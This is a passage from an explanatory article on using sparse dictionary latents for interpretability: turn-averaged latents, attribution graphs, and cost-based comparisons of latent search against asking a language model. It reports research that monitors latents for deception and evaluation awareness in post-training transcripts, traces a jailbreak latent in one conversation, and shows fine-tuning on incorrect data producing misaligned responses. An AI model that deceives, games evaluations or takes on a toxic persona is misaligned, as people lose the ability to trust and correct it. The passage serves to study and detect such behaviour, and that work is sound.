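In a larger test, a language model judge used the latents' descriptions to pick the right turn out of ten. It succeeded 95% of the time with the ordinary dictionary, using each latent's highest activation in the turn, and 74% with the turn-averaged one. When asked which description of a turn was more complete, the judge preferred the turn-averaged latents about 80% of the time. This preference depended on the judge's set-up, since the same model showed no preference when the team supplied the beginning of its answer, although three other set-ups all favoured turn-averaging.

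The saving is clearest in attribution graphs. For a conversation of 10 turns and 250 tokens, with four layers and 128 latents per layer, the graph has about 128,000 nodes if each token has its own set of latents, and about 5,000 if each turn does. Der and colleagues used a per-turn graph to study a 14-turn conversation that ended in repetitive nonsense. They traced the nonsense to a latent for jailbreak prompts, and from there to latents for nuclear weapons and safety disclaimers in earlier turns. A graph built from the ordinary dictionary led instead to latents for chemical names and JSON, a data format.

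That example came from one conversation, and the team assembled the final graph by hand. In 300 other conversations, the turn-averaged graphs predicted the effects of interventions less well than graphs from ordinary latents, and left more of the model's computation unexplained. A *nested* dictionary, which learns both kinds of latent together, explained the most computation. Anthropic has not reported using turn-averaging on Claude, so its value on very large models is unknown.

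### Searching and comparing large text collections

Researchers can also use dictionaries to study the data instead of the model. Anthropic did this on a large scale for Claude Opus 4.6. It picked latents for evaluation awareness, deception, distress and other concepts, monitored them on a fraction of the post-training transcripts, and had Claude filter the transcripts that these latents flagged.

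Wang and colleagues tested whether latents could reveal bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples and measured the activity of the toxic persona latent. Its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, whereas misaligned responses appeared only when 25% of the health advice examples or 75% of the code examples were incorrect. The team could also find important latents without testing for misalignment. When they ranked latents by their change in activity on 100 examples from each training set, the toxic persona latent and the three strongest sarcasm latents were all in the top 100, although two of the ten important latents fell outside the top 1,000.

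The natural comparison is with having a language model read the training examples. Reading 6,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost about 30 cents at the Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite prices used earlier. This might catch obviously bad advice just as early, though subtle errors would be harder to catch.

For larger collections, the costs depend on the number of questions. With a million documents of 500 tokens each, asking a language model one question about every document costs about $50. Running the documents through an 8-billion-parameter model and a dictionary with 131,072 latents takes about six hours on the chip assumed in the break-even example, or $18 at an assumed $3 an hour. Labelling the latents adds about $25. The total is therefore about $43 with an existing dictionary, or $103 if the dictionary must first be trained for $60.

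By this estimate, the dictionary costs about as much as asking the language model one or two questions, and its results can then be searched for any concept that has a latent. The cost advantage is smaller if the language model answers many questions at once. Putting 100 questions in one prompt, with 1,500 tokens of questions and 200 tokens of answers per document, would cost about $280 in total. At these prices, saving money is a weak reason to choose a dictionary. A better one is that nobody has to write the questions in advance, although in the earlier comparison of model responses, a language model that proposed its own differences did about as well.

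The language model is more accurate, since prompting clearly beat latents chosen by their descriptions in AxBench's detection test. Anthropic's two-stage approach partly solves this problem. If latents flag 1% of the million documents, a language model can check them for about 50 cents and remove the false alarms. This doesn't recover documents that the latents missed, so someone would also need to check a random sample of the other 99%.
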